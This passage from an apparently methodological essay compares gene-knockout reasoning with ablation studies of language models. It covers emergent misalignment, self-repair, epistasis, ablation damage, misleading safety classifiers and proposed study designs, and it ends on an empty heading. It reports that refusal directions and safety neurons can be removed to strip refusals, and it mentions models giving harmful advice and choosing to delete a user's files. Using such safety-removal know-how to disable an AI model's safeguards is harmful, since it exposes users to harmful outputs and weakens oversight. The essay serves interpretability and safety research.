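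Models with the weights removed still learned the narrow task. An automatic judge scored how strongly answers showed the trained behaviour on a scale from 0 to 10. Models without narrow training scored at most 0.54, while trained models had similarly high scores whether or not the weights had been removed. The trained models differed outside the narrow task. After training on bad medical advice, the unaltered Qwen 14B told a user who had had enough of her husband to consider stealing from him, while the version without the weights suggested couples therapy.

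Removing random weights did not reduce the spread of misalignment. Removing weights chosen for one kind of bad advice often reduced the spread from another, which suggests that the different kinds spread misalignment through a shared mechanism. Removing weights occasionally did harm, such as a significant loss of coding ability in Qwen 14B when the weights chosen for bad advice about extreme sports were removed. The scoring could also exaggerate the benefit because it doesn't count incoherent answers as misaligned, though the altered models' printed answers are coherent.

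Orgad and colleagues also removed the weights that support harmful answers to harmful requests. This reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by a much smaller amount. Complying with a harmful request and volunteering harmful advice therefore seem to depend on largely different weights.

Unlike most ablations of language models, this experiment resembles an ordinary mouse knockout, because the weights were missing while the new behaviour developed. The weights that had supported the bad advice were gone, so the models must have learned it through others. The advice returned but mostly stayed within its subject, which is good evidence that learning the narrow task need not cause broad misalignment.

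## When a knockout misleads: backup components and damage from the ablation

Animals can adapt to a missing gene, much as the models that Orgad and colleagues trained adapted to missing weights. A knockout can then make an important gene look dispensable. Researchers make the opposite mistake when removing a component damages the whole model and they treat that damage as evidence of what the component does.

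### Why knockouts and knockdowns disagree

A knockout changes a gene's DNA permanently. A knockdown leaves the DNA intact and reduces the gene's output, usually for a limited time. In RNA interference, for example, researchers introduce a short piece of RNA that makes the cell destroy the messenger RNA it produces from the gene. Knockouts and knockdowns often have different effects, even when they target the same gene.

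Knocking down *egfl7*, a gene active in the lining of blood vessels, causes severe vessel defects in zebrafish, but most fish with a mutated *egfl7* have no obvious defects (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017, *Genetic compensation*). The mutants, unlike the knocked-down fish, make more of some other proteins, the Emilins, which appear to do part of the missing protein's work. Geneticists call this genetic compensation.

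Compensation sometimes follows directly from the loss of a protein. The mouse protein RPL22 normally suppresses the gene for a close relative, so mice without RPL22 make more of the relative and still produce proteins normally. In other cases the cell seems to respond to the mutation itself. Zebrafish with a mutated *vegfaa* gene express more of the related gene *vegfab*, while fish in which researchers only block the Vegfaa protein develop similar defects without this increase. Mouse cells without β-actin make more γ-actin and continue to do so after researchers restore β-actin, so a rescue experiment may not reverse every effect of a knockout.

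The timing of a knockout can also matter. Mice that lack *Sirt1* throughout the body have no obvious liver defects, but mice that lack it only in liver cells develop fatty liver. One explanation El-Brolosy and Stainier consider is that a compensating network forms while the embryo develops. Most ablations of language models are closer to knockdowns in this respect, because the model has no chance to learn a substitute.

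### Knocking down a gene that is already gone

A mismatch can also arise because the knockdown is toxic or disables other genes, which geneticists call an off-target effect. Researchers can check for this by applying the knockdown to an animal that already lacks the gene. Any effect the knockdown still has must be off-target. If the effect disappears, the knockdown was probably accurate, and compensation becomes the more likely explanation for the healthy mutants.

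In mouse cells, knocking down *Azi1* reduces the growth of cilia, the hair-like structures on a cell's surface, but cells with a mutated *Azi1* grow cilia normally. Applying the knockdown to the mutant cells had no effect. Similarly, knocking down *egfl7* in zebrafish that already had a mutated *egfl7* caused few or no defects. This is good evidence that the mutants compensate for the damaged gene, but it isn't conclusive, because the extra Emilin proteins in the zebrafish mutants might also protect their blood vessels against a side effect of the knockdown.

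A similar result in fruit flies has the opposite explanation from the zebrafish one. Scanlan and Robin (2024), in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, studied two genes they suspected of helping to control insect hormones. Flies without either gene are viable and fertile, while knockdowns cause defects, which Scanlan and Robin attribute to off-target effects or other artefacts. If a knockdown still causes defects in flies that already lack its target gene, the loss of that gene can't be the cause.

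Mistakes of this kind can influence a whole field. *The neuronal migration hypothesis of dyslexia* (Guidi, Velayos‐Baeza and colleagues, 2018) reviews the idea that dyslexia arises when newborn neurons fail to reach their proper place in the brain. Researchers had supported this idea partly by knocking down *DCDC2*, a gene linked to dyslexia, in unborn rats, but the review finds that more recent evidence does not support it. The control animals in such experiments receive an RNA with no predicted target, which shows how the procedure affects the brain but not whether the *DCDC2* RNA also disabled other genes.

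The same check would work in a language model. In Fafuła's study, removing the refusal direction made a model's stock forecasts more optimistic. A researcher could make the same edit to a version of the model that never learned to refuse. If its forecasts also became more optimistic, losing refusal could not be the cause.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models can also compensate for a missing component within a single run, without any training. This is now usually called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues called it the hydra effect in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda explored it further in 2024. It can happen because later layers take the output of earlier ones as input. A component that contributes little when an earlier one has done the job may contribute more when the earlier output is missing, much as the relative of RPL22 becomes more active when RPL22 is gone.

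Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, designed a search for safety neurons that accounts for self-repair. They studied ten vision-language models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, which accept images as well as text. Each model had about a million candidate neurons, counting individual outputs of the attention heads as neurons.

They first screened for neurons whose activity correlates with refusal. They gave each model 900 harmful and 900 harmless questions, and kept only the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones it answered, so that a neuron had to track what the model did and not just the subject of the question. Simple classifiers then picked out the 1,800 to 2,300 neurons per model whose activity differed most between the two groups.

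A neuron can track refusal without causing it, so the researchers then used mean-activation patching. On 250 harmful questions, they replaced a candidate's activity with its average on harmless questions and measured how far the probability of a typical refusal opening fell. Because almost any change shifts a model's probabilities a little, they did the same to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate list, spread over the layers in the same proportions. Each candidate's score was

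*Z* = (*D* − *m*) / *s*

where *D* is the candidate's average effect, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the control neurons' effects. They set the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the neurons they confirmed should be false positives. This assumes that the control effects follow a bell curve, and 300 neurons are too few to check the extremes of the curve, where the threshold lies.

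Finally, they held all the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the search on the altered model, for three rounds in total. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in refusals after removing all the neurons from the three rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | New questions from the same sources | Questions from another source |
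|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34 | 10 | 4 | −33.0 | −21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 | −21.0 | −16.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 | −9.0 | −7.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 | −17.5 | −2.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 | −29.5 | −8.0 |

Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the neurons, so a single search would have missed many. Three rounds probably missed some too, because in Gemma the third round found as many as the second. In a further test with direct harmful requests, removing all the identified neurons lowered refusal rates from 72–98% to 6–90%, depending on the model, so refusal stayed largely intact in some models.

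The neurons from later rounds are not all backups. Some may have narrowly missed the threshold in the first round and passed it in the second, when the researchers drew new control neurons. A true backup has a larger effect when the main component is missing than when it is present. Showing this requires comparing the effects of removing each component alone with the effect of removing both together.

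### Measuring epistasis

Geneticists call the difference between joint and single effects epistasis:

epistasis = (effect of removing A and B together) − (effect of removing A + effect of removing B)

Suppose removing either of two parts lowers the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, and removing both lowers it by 80. The epistasis is 80 − (5 + 5) = 70 points. A researcher who removed only one part at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although together they support most of the model's refusals.

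The figure depends on the scale. If the model originally refuses 95% of requests, the odds of a refusal are 19 to 1. Removing one part lowers the rate to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, which multiplies the odds by 9/19. If removing the second part multiplied them by 9/19 again, they would be about 4.3 to 1, a refusal rate of 81%. On the odds scale, we should therefore expect a joint effect of 14 points even without an interaction, which leaves 66 points unexplained. The conclusion still holds here, but a joint effect of 14 points would have counted as epistasis on the percentage-point scale and not on the odds scale.

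More than two components may back each other up. Mice have three cyclin D genes, which help cells divide, and losing any one causes only minimal defects. When researchers knock out two, the third becomes more active, and the mice have minor defects only in tissues where this does not happen.

Testing every combination of neurons in a large model is impractical, because a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs. The repeated search of Li and colleagues is a sensible shortcut, but it can find a backup only after silencing the component that the backup replaces. If two neurons each compensate so well for the loss of the other that removing either one changes nothing, the first round will confirm neither, and both will remain active in every later round.

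Epistasis can also be negative, with a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found this in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells. Removing two related features together had on average 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. If removing either of two parts lowered refusal by 40 points, a ratio of 0.74 would mean that removing both lowered it by 59 points instead of 80, an epistasis of −21.

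Kendiukhov describes this as redundancy, but pure backups would produce the opposite pattern. If either feature could do the job alone, removing one would have little effect and removing both would have a large one. A joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects is more likely when the features are steps in the same chain, so that removing one already breaks it, or when their information overlaps so much that removing one takes away part of the other. The limits of the measure can also produce this result. If removing either of two parts lowers refusal from 95% to 35%, removing both can't lower it by 120 points, because refusal can't fall below zero.

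### How ablation pushes activations out of range

Backup components make an ablated component look less important than it is, while damage from the ablation makes it look more important. This damage often occurs because the ablation gives later layers an input they never received in training. All of the common ablation methods can do this.

| Type of ablation | Replacement for the original activity | How it can leave the normal range |
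|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | A neuron whose activity always lies between 3 and 5 never produces a zero. |
| Mean | The average over some reference prompts | A neuron that produces either 0 or 10 may have an average of 5, which it never produces. |
| Directional | The activation without its component along a direction | Activity along the direction becomes zero, even if ordinary text always puts it far from zero. |

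Li and colleagues chose mean ablation over zero ablation for this reason, and checked that patching barely changed the overall length of the activations. But a typical value can still be wrong in context. If a neuron is held at its average for harmless inputs while thousands of others still respond to a harmful question, the result may be a combination of activations that no real text would produce.

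The damage from directional ablation is easiest to analyse in the last layer, where no later layer can alter the result. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, show that there the ablation changes the score of each possible next token as follows:

new score = *c* × (old score − √*d* × cos *θ* × *f*)

Here *d* is the number of dimensions, *θ* is the angle between the activation and the direction, and *f* is a number for each token that depends only on the direction and the model's weights. The positive number *c* is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect which token scores highest. The direction therefore determines which tokens gain or lose, and cos *θ* determines by how much.

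Ablating the refusal direction leaves harmless text unaffected only if the text's activations are orthogonal to that direction (cos *θ* = 0). Activations in the last layer all point in roughly the same direction, whatever the text is about. If the refusal direction overlaps with this shared direction, ablating it will affect everything the model writes. In Llama 3.2 3B, cos *θ* averaged 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones, so the ablation disturbed harmless text almost as strongly as harmful text.

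When the change in scores is large compared with the normal differences between tokens' scores, the same few tokens score highest at every step and the model repeats itself. Among the eight models Dang and Ngo tested, this happened in Gemma 2 9B, which produced repetitive text on half of the prompts. After they corrected for the overlap, it did so on 1%. These results apply to ablation in the last layer. Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer, where the effects can add up or cancel out in ways the formula doesn't cover.

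### Scoring a damaged model

Automatic scorers can misclassify such damage as harmful output. Dang and Ngo gave 120 of Gemma's repetitive outputs to two widely used classifiers. The HarmBench classifier rated 1.7% of them harmful, while Llama Guard 3 rated 98.3% harmful. The two agreed on fluent outputs. When scored with Llama Guard, the original ablation seemed to produce harmful answers to 64.8% of requests and the corrected one to 18.4%. When the researchers counted repetitive outputs as failures rather than harmful answers, the rates were 15.8% and 17.3%, and the apparent 46-point difference disappeared.

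This weakens the evidence from *SafeSeek*, because Yu and colleagues relied on Llama Guard 3 to show that removing a model's safety components made its answers harmful. Gibberish could have inflated their result. The model's modest drop on MMLU is limited reassurance, because none of Dang and Ngo's ablations changed MMLU scores by more than 0.7 points, even the one that made Gemma repeat itself.

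Open-ended answers are more sensitive, but they can overstate the damage because an answer can change without getting worse. In one model, ablation substantially changed the wording of up to 88% of harmless answers, but in nearly every comparison an automatic judge had no strong preference between the old answers and the new ones.

A study comparing language models with the brain gives a more extreme case of damage. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the activations of six language models to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. When they zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most across all three languages, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%. They take this as evidence that these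 weights support something the models share with the brain.

The removal also destroyed the models' general language ability. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Random guessing among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model did much worse than chance. Performance on almost any task that requires understanding a story would probably have declined.

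Cui and colleagues acknowledge that general degradation may explain part of the result. They point out that removing random weights did less harm and that the losses were concentrated in language areas of the brain, but agree that this doesn't rule it out. They suggest removing different proportions of the weights, and comparing removals that damage language ability equally. Their tests that removed weights important for only one language are more informative, because the models kept working. In their example model, these removals mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of the matching language.

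### Controls that disturb the model equally

Researchers usually check for general damage by removing an equal number of random components. This control is less reliable when the two removals do different amounts of damage, and removing equal numbers rarely does equal damage. Cui and colleagues removed the 1% of weights they found to be most important, so removing a random 1% will almost always do less harm, whatever function the important weights serve.

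Removing a single random direction is an even weaker control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.02%. Subtracting it changes the activation very little, so it is unsurprising when refusal or moral judgement stays intact.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, matched the disturbance instead. They added harmful words to requests that didn't otherwise involve them. In eight models, these words shifted the activations along a common direction just before the answer began. Adding this direction increased refusal, and subtracting it reduced it.

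To measure the disturbance, they compared the probabilities of the next token on harmless prompts with and without the change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is a token's original probability and *q* its new one. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. Random directions of the same length disturbed harmless outputs less than the real direction did. The researchers had to make them 1.7 to 4.7 times as long, depending on the model, before the disturbance was equal.

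Even then, the random directions moved refusal less than the real one in all eight models. In a more detailed test on Qwen3.5-4B, the real direction moved refusal 8.3 points the intended way, a scrambled version of it moved refusal 2.8 points the same way, and a matched random direction moved it 0.5 points the opposite way. General disturbance therefore can't explain most of the effect. The method is harder to apply to ablation, because ablation can remove only as much of a random direction as the activation contains.

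The effect of removing many random directions at once may be large. When Li and colleagues removed the 50 directions that best separated harmful from harmless images in Qwen2.5-VL, refusals fell by 53 points. Removing 50 random directions lowered refusals by 25 points, so nearly half of the apparent effect could have come from removing any 50 directions.

The number of random directions researchers test also matters. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) computed a direction that separates descriptions of pain from those of fear, bodily sensation and other states. They added it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 32B and had the model choose between two buttons, one of which would supposedly relieve its pain but do some harm, such as deleting the user's files. The model chose the harmful button 44% of the time, compared with 22% under the median random direction. But 22 of the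 100 random directions had at least as large an effect as the pain direction. Comparing it only with the average would have made the result look far more specific than it is. The evidence was much stronger when the harmful button offered no relief. In each of four such tests, at most five of the 100 random directions matched the pain direction.

### Null results that mean little

Tagliabue and colleagues also removed the pain direction from the weights of 25 open models. They then gave the models 100 conversations in which the user insulted them, dismissed them, repeatedly rejected their work or otherwise mistreated them. In 24 of the 25 models, the removal left the answers essentially unchanged. This doesn't rule out that the direction plays a role in how models respond to hostility.

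The ablation itself seems to have worked. The main method reduced activity along the pain direction to zero at every layer. Some other methods reduced it by only about 40%, and the researchers trusted their results less.

The larger problem is that the models showed no distress before the direction was removed, so removing it could not have stopped any. They mostly agreed with the user or explained that an AI has no human feelings. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude only that the removal did not change these particular responses. Adding the direction did produce expressions of distress in all 25 models, so the direction can affect what they write.

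The exception was Gemma 2 2B, the smallest chat model they tested. After they removed two versions of the pain direction, it treated the user's hostility as a joke in 26 of 100 answers. It never did so before the removal, or after they removed a fear direction, a negative-emotion direction or a random one. Gemma had originally taken these users seriously, so the removal could take that behaviour away. This is only one model of 25, and a quite different model might have shown the same effect if its usual answers had been less uniform.

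Li and colleagues searched for neurons that make models refuse harmful images and found none in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking or Gemma-4-31B. GLM had refused only 5.7% of the image prompts, so there were almost no refusals to explain, and the researchers call that result uninformative. Gemma had refused more than 90%, so the failure to find individual neurons behind its refusals suggests that they depend on many parts of the model, or on parts that can replace each other.

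A null result can also mislead when the ablation is too weak. After Dang and Ngo removed the standard refusal direction from the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B, 86% of its answers to harmful requests still opened with a refusal. This could have been mistaken for evidence that refusal in this model depends on something else. When they corrected the direction for its overlap with ordinary text, the share fell to 19%.

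## How to design an ablation study that separates the explanations

An ablation that is too weak can hide a component's role, and one that damages the whole model can suggest a role the component doesn't have. Researchers have remedies for both problems but have mostly used them one or two at a time. A study that combined them would have seven steps, followed by three tests of whether a side effect is direct or mediated. All seven steps and two of the tests have at least a partial precedent in research on language models. The remaining test, which compares several unrelated ways of removing refusal, is a proposal carried over from genetics.

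### Fixing the list of traits

A researcher who picks the traits after seeing the results can report only the ones that changed. The mouse consortium avoids this by giving every knockout line the same tests. Siu and colleagues came close to doing the same with their 18 datasets, but most researchers who ablate refusal choose their own tests.

The list of behaviours to measure should include refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, recognizing harm and producing harmful content, along with behaviours that have no obvious connection to safety. It should also distinguish between the alternatives to refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports an ablation in which Gemma 2 9B's formal refusals of questions about itself fell from 65% to 40%. But deflections, in which the model changes the subject or the framing, rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% of the answers neither formally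 refused nor deflected.

Researchers also need to choose a scoring method in advance. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how often two small models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Searching the replies for the correct answer missed many cases, because a model that gives in often names the answer it is abandoning ("it's not Mars, it's Venus"). When an automatic judge looked for the final answer instead, the measured rate rose by about 18 percentage points in one model and 24 in the other.

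Preregistration makes such choices binding. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, preregistered six predictions for each model, each with a numerical pass mark. The study locked these predictions before computing any result on the test data, then reported every outcome, including the failures. A small pilot should come before the predictions, since one of the study's predictions failed mainly because almost no answer could fall below the chosen confidence threshold.

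### Finding the component on one dataset and testing it on another

With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups of activations. For example, Aamir and Bin Adil used 52 conversations about 13 questions to compute a direction that separated those in which Qwen2.5 1.5B gave in from those in which it held firm. They scored the direction by the chance that a random conversation in which the model gave in lies further along it than a random one in which it held firm, so guessing scores 0.5. The direction scored 0.81 on the conversations used to compute it but 0.53 on new questions.

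The researchers held out whole questions because conversations about the same question are nearly identical. With more data, the best scores on unseen questions were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in a Llama model, well below the 0.70 they had set as the minimum in advance. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to look for a direction that separates conversations where the user had objected from those where the user hadn't. It scored 1.0 in both models, so the procedure can find a direction when a clear one exists.

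Zhang and colleagues divided both their prompts and the harmful words they added to them into four groups, and tested each direction only on prompts and words they had not used to compute it. An ablation study of refusal could similarly hold out whole kinds of harm. If researchers find a component using some requests about weapons and test it only on others, it may still have little to do with refusing hate speech.

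### Removing the component by degrees

Weakening a gene often affects fewer traits than knocking it out, which is why this step varies the strength of the ablation. In a model, researchers can subtract a quarter, a half or all of the activity along a direction and plot every trait against the dose. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind that also measured ability on harmless tasks. In every model where refusal eventually failed both in conversation and when working through external tools, it failed at a lower dose with tools. A single large dose would have hidden this difference.

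Two behaviours that change at different doses may still share a mechanism, because one may just be more fragile, as with a single dissociation. Dose-response curves are more useful for identifying general damage. A side effect that appears only at doses where the model also gets worse at ordinary text is probably not specific to the ablated component.

The full dose needs a check too, because subtracting a direction may not remove the information it seems to carry. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small classifiers (probes) to read a variable from a model's activations, then subtracted the direction each probe used. New probes trained on the altered activations were as accurate as the old ones. In one model, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988.

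Jiang explains this with an activation that stores the same fact twice, as (*y*, *y*). Subtracting the first number leaves (0, *y*). If later layers read the first number, the model fails even though the fact is still stored. If they read the second, nothing changes even though the model depends on the fact. So neither result shows whether the model needs the fact. Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

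The same check would clarify what a refusal ablation removes. If a new probe can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after the ablation, the information about harm has survived, although later layers may no longer be able to use it.

### Comparing the ablation with equally damaging controls

Researchers have matched control ablations in several ways. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), for example, removed 26 sparse-autoencoder features linked to self-correction. As controls, it removed three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly. Only removing the linked features reduced self-correction.

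Another option is to build the control the same way as the real component. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a control direction computed from two sets of harmless recordings. This is a much stricter control than a random direction. In the same study, ablating the refusal direction at one layer moved the model's refusal score by about 7 units, while random directions moved it by at most 0.02. Almost any direction computed from real activations would probably have moved it more than the random ones did.

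The most useful control for studying side effects would do as much general damage as the real ablation. Zhang and colleagues' random directions did this after being lengthened. Researchers can't strengthen an ablation that way, but they could remove more random directions until the damage matches that of the real ablation.

An ablation study also needs many random controls and a measure of how much their effects vary. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that removing certain attention heads had 34 times the average effect of removing random ones. The average random effect was −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1 over ten random sets, so the real effect must have been about 17 points, or a little over three standard deviations from the random average. That is good evidence, but the ratio makes it look stronger than it is, mainly because the average random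 effect is close to zero.

Researchers can sometimes avoid most of the damage an ablation causes. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) concerns a direction through which a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Removing this direction at every token made some of the 19 models worse at predicting ordinary text. Most of the damage came from editing the first token, to which attention heads often attend by default. Leaving that token alone kept the increase in perplexity to at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 models, and the ablation worked as well as before.

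A final check is to change what replaces the removed activity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with average activity instead of zeros. A side effect that appears with only one kind of replacement is likely spurious.

### Using tasks without refusals and repeating across models

Some of the tasks should never call for refusal, as with Fafuła's stock forecasts, and these should include simple measures of competence. Fafuła checked whether the altered models still named a concrete event that would change their forecast. Both versions of Qwen did so every time, while Gemma's rate fell from 95% to 85%. General damage is therefore a less plausible explanation for Qwen's increased optimism than for Gemma's.

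Zhang and colleagues set a good example for replication by developing every procedure on one model, then confirming the results on seven others. Results from a single model can be badly misleading. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Qwen gave in more often when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user sounded upset, while Llama did the opposite. Both differences were statistically significant.

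The models should also differ in how they learned to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models with three methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, the component with the largest effect on refusal was an attention head when the model learned from example answers, and an MLP layer when the examples also explained the safety decision. In Gemma 2 9B, over-refusal was 36% without the explanations and 0.8% with them. Five sizes of one model family with the same safety training are therefore closer to one replication than to five.

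### Correcting for many tests

Measuring 40 traits in five models takes 200 tests, of which about ten would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 here. *PolarMorphism enables discovery of shared genetic variants across multiple traits* (von Berg, ten Dam and colleagues, 2022) used this correction to compare 780 pairs of human traits, with a threshold of 0.000064.

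The Holm correction, which Zhang and colleagues used, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Both corrections suit a few predictions made in advance. For a broad search, geneticists often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those reported. *White Matter Integrity and Nicotine Dependence* (Ye, Mo and colleagues, 2021) set it at 15%, so about three of every 20 genetic variants that passed could be false.

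With thresholds this strict, a non-significant result is poor evidence that a trait is unchanged. To show that a trait is unchanged, researchers have to state the largest change they would tolerate and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. Zhang and colleagues did this for one measure of harmful answers. They allowed a rise of 0.02, but the interval reached 0.024, so they reported that the result failed the check.

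### Measuring selectivity

A single number can summarize how far an ablation affects only its target. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, define

selectivity = (change in the target behaviour) / (largest change in any other behaviour)

Both changes are absolute values in percentage points. A denominator below 1 counts as 1, so a side effect near zero can't produce an enormous ratio.

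Vennemeyer and colleagues used this measure to test whether models have separate representations for agreeing with a user's false claims, agreeing with true ones, and praising the user. They added a direction for each behaviour to the activations of three models. In Qwen3 30B, the direction for false agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 points, averaged over layers, while the larger of the other two changes averaged 1.0. In Llama 3.1 8B, the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points, but its side effects were also larger, at 7.9. They recommend reporting the changes as well as the ratio, because the ratio alone would hide this difference in size.

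Selectivity also depends on how many behaviours a study measures. Suppose an ablation lowers refusal by 90 points and affects nothing else, but each of 18 other scores has a random error of 2 points. The largest of the 18 changes will typically be about 4 points, so the selectivity will be a little over 20. If the study measured only two other behaviours, the selectivity would usually be higher, even though the ablation is equally specific. Comparing selectivity between studies therefore makes sense only if their lists of behaviours are similar.

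### Removing refusal in several unrelated ways

Selectivity doesn't show why a side effect occurs. One approach is to see whether the side effect depends on how refusal was lost. If losing refusal itself makes a model more sycophantic, every method of removing refusal should increase sycophancy, and methods that remove more refusal should increase it more. For each method,

side effect = *b* × (change in refusal) + (direct effect of the method)

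where *b* is the same for all of them. If the side effect is entirely mediated, the last term is zero and the results lie on a straight line through the origin. If it is direct, it will appear with some methods and not others.

Geneticists use the same reasoning in Mendelian randomization, which tests whether one trait causes another by comparing many genetic variants that affect the first trait. The LDL analysis with eight variants is an example. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) compares the method to a clinical trial, because inheritance assigns variants to people more or less at random. *Inferring the Direction of a Causal Link and Estimating Its Effect* (2020) sets out its three conditions. The variant must be associated with the first trait, be unrelated to anything else that influences both traits, and affect the second trait only through the first.

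Researchers can already remove refusal in several ways, including ablating a direction and deleting weights. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports silencing 0.1% of MLP activity in eight models, which lowered refusals from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 90% to 34% in Llama 3.1 8B. Partial losses like Llama's are useful because researchers can check whether side effects shrink in proportion when less refusal is lost. Nobody in these studies has compared the side effects of several such methods in the same model.

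The main weakness is that the methods may not be independent. Ye and colleagues found 272 variants whose association with smoking seemed to run through the brain's white matter, but most of them were in or near two genes, so they amount to far fewer than 272 separate pieces of evidence. Similarly, the 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues computed seem to share a component. If that component also affects sycophancy by another route, all 11 will change sycophancy in proportion to the loss of refusal, and a direct effect will look mediated. The same thing happens if every method weakens the model's recognition of harm, and this changes both refusal and sycophancy. Including a method that acts only on layers after the model has recognized the harm would help rule out this second possibility.

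The methods must also replace refusals with the same kind of answer. In the neuron experiment, refusals fell by an average of 54 points in the four Llama models, but a score for harmful compliance rose by only 6%, compared with 31% in the Qwen models. Many of the Llama models' refusals must therefore have been replaced by something other than useful harmful answers. A method that turns refusals into warnings may leave sycophancy unchanged even if full compliance would increase it. Finally, the relationship between refusal and sycophancy may not be linear. If sycophancy rises only once nearly all refusals have gone, the weaker methods will wrongly suggest a direct effect.

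### Restoring the signal that carries the refusal decision

A more direct approach is to ablate the component and then restore only the later signal that makes the model refuse. Any side effect that disappears was caused by losing that signal, and any that remains was caused by something else the ablation changed. This resembles supplying a mutant yeast strain with the one molecule it can't make.

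Let *S*(component, signal) be the model's sycophancy score, where each of the two can be in its intact or its ablated state. Then

total effect = *S*(ablated, ablated) − *S*(intact, intact)

direct effect = *S*(ablated, intact) − *S*(intact, intact)

mediated effect = *S*(ablated, ablated) − *S*(ablated, intact)

The direct and mediated effects always add up to the total effect. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) presents this kind of analysis, called causal mediation analysis, as a general framework for experiments on language models. The middle state, an ablated component with an intact signal, never occurs naturally. In people, researchers have to estimate it using statistical assumptions, but in a model they can record the signal from an intact run and insert it into an ablated one.

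*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) distinguishes such natural effects from controlled effects, for which researchers hold the signal at one chosen value. Recording the refusal signal separately for each prompt seems better than setting it to the same level on every prompt, which would be simpler but would give harmless prompts a level they never normally have.

The closest precedent is *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026). Using 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, researchers copied the output of certain attention layers from one prompt to the other, which changed the model's tendency to refuse. They then restored the original output of certain later MLPs, which removed a substantial part of the change in most of the models and settings tested. They applied the method to refusal, so the remaining step is to measure other traits during the same runs.

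The split is meaningful only if the ablated component acts before the signal and is distinct from it. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer, so restoring activity along that direction would undo the ablation. Every side effect would then vanish, which would make them all seem to be mediated. Researchers would have to ablate something earlier, such as a set of neurons in the first half of the model.

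They also have to restore the right amount. If they restore too little, refusal doesn't return and mediated effects look direct. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that changing the activations at a single token was enough to make Qwen2.5 7B release an answer it was withholding, but restoring a refusal took changes at many tokens. If they restore too much, they also repair other functions, and direct effects look mediated. Restoring all of a layer's output would probably do this. One safeguard is to check that refusal returns, and that a random signal of the same size doesn't restore it. In *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), restoring activity along the refusal direction brought refusal back in 11 of 13 selected cases, compared with 1 of 13 for a random direction.

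Interactions are harder to deal with, but measuring the mediated effect in a second way would at least reveal them. Besides restoring the signal after ablation, researchers could leave the component intact and insert the ablated signal. If inserting it raises sycophancy by 4 points, while restoring the signal after ablation lowers it by 9, then 5 points appear only when both the component and the signal are altered. As in epistasis, those 5 points can't be attributed to either route alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) is about such hidden interactions in activation patching, the general name for copying activity between runs.

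Direct and mediated effects can also cancel out. Ye and colleagues follow a standard classification in which mediation is complementary if the two effects have the same sign and competitive if they have opposite signs. A direct effect of −8 points and a mediated effect of +9 would add up to +1, and a study that measured only the total effect would report no side effect.

### Ablating a model without safety training

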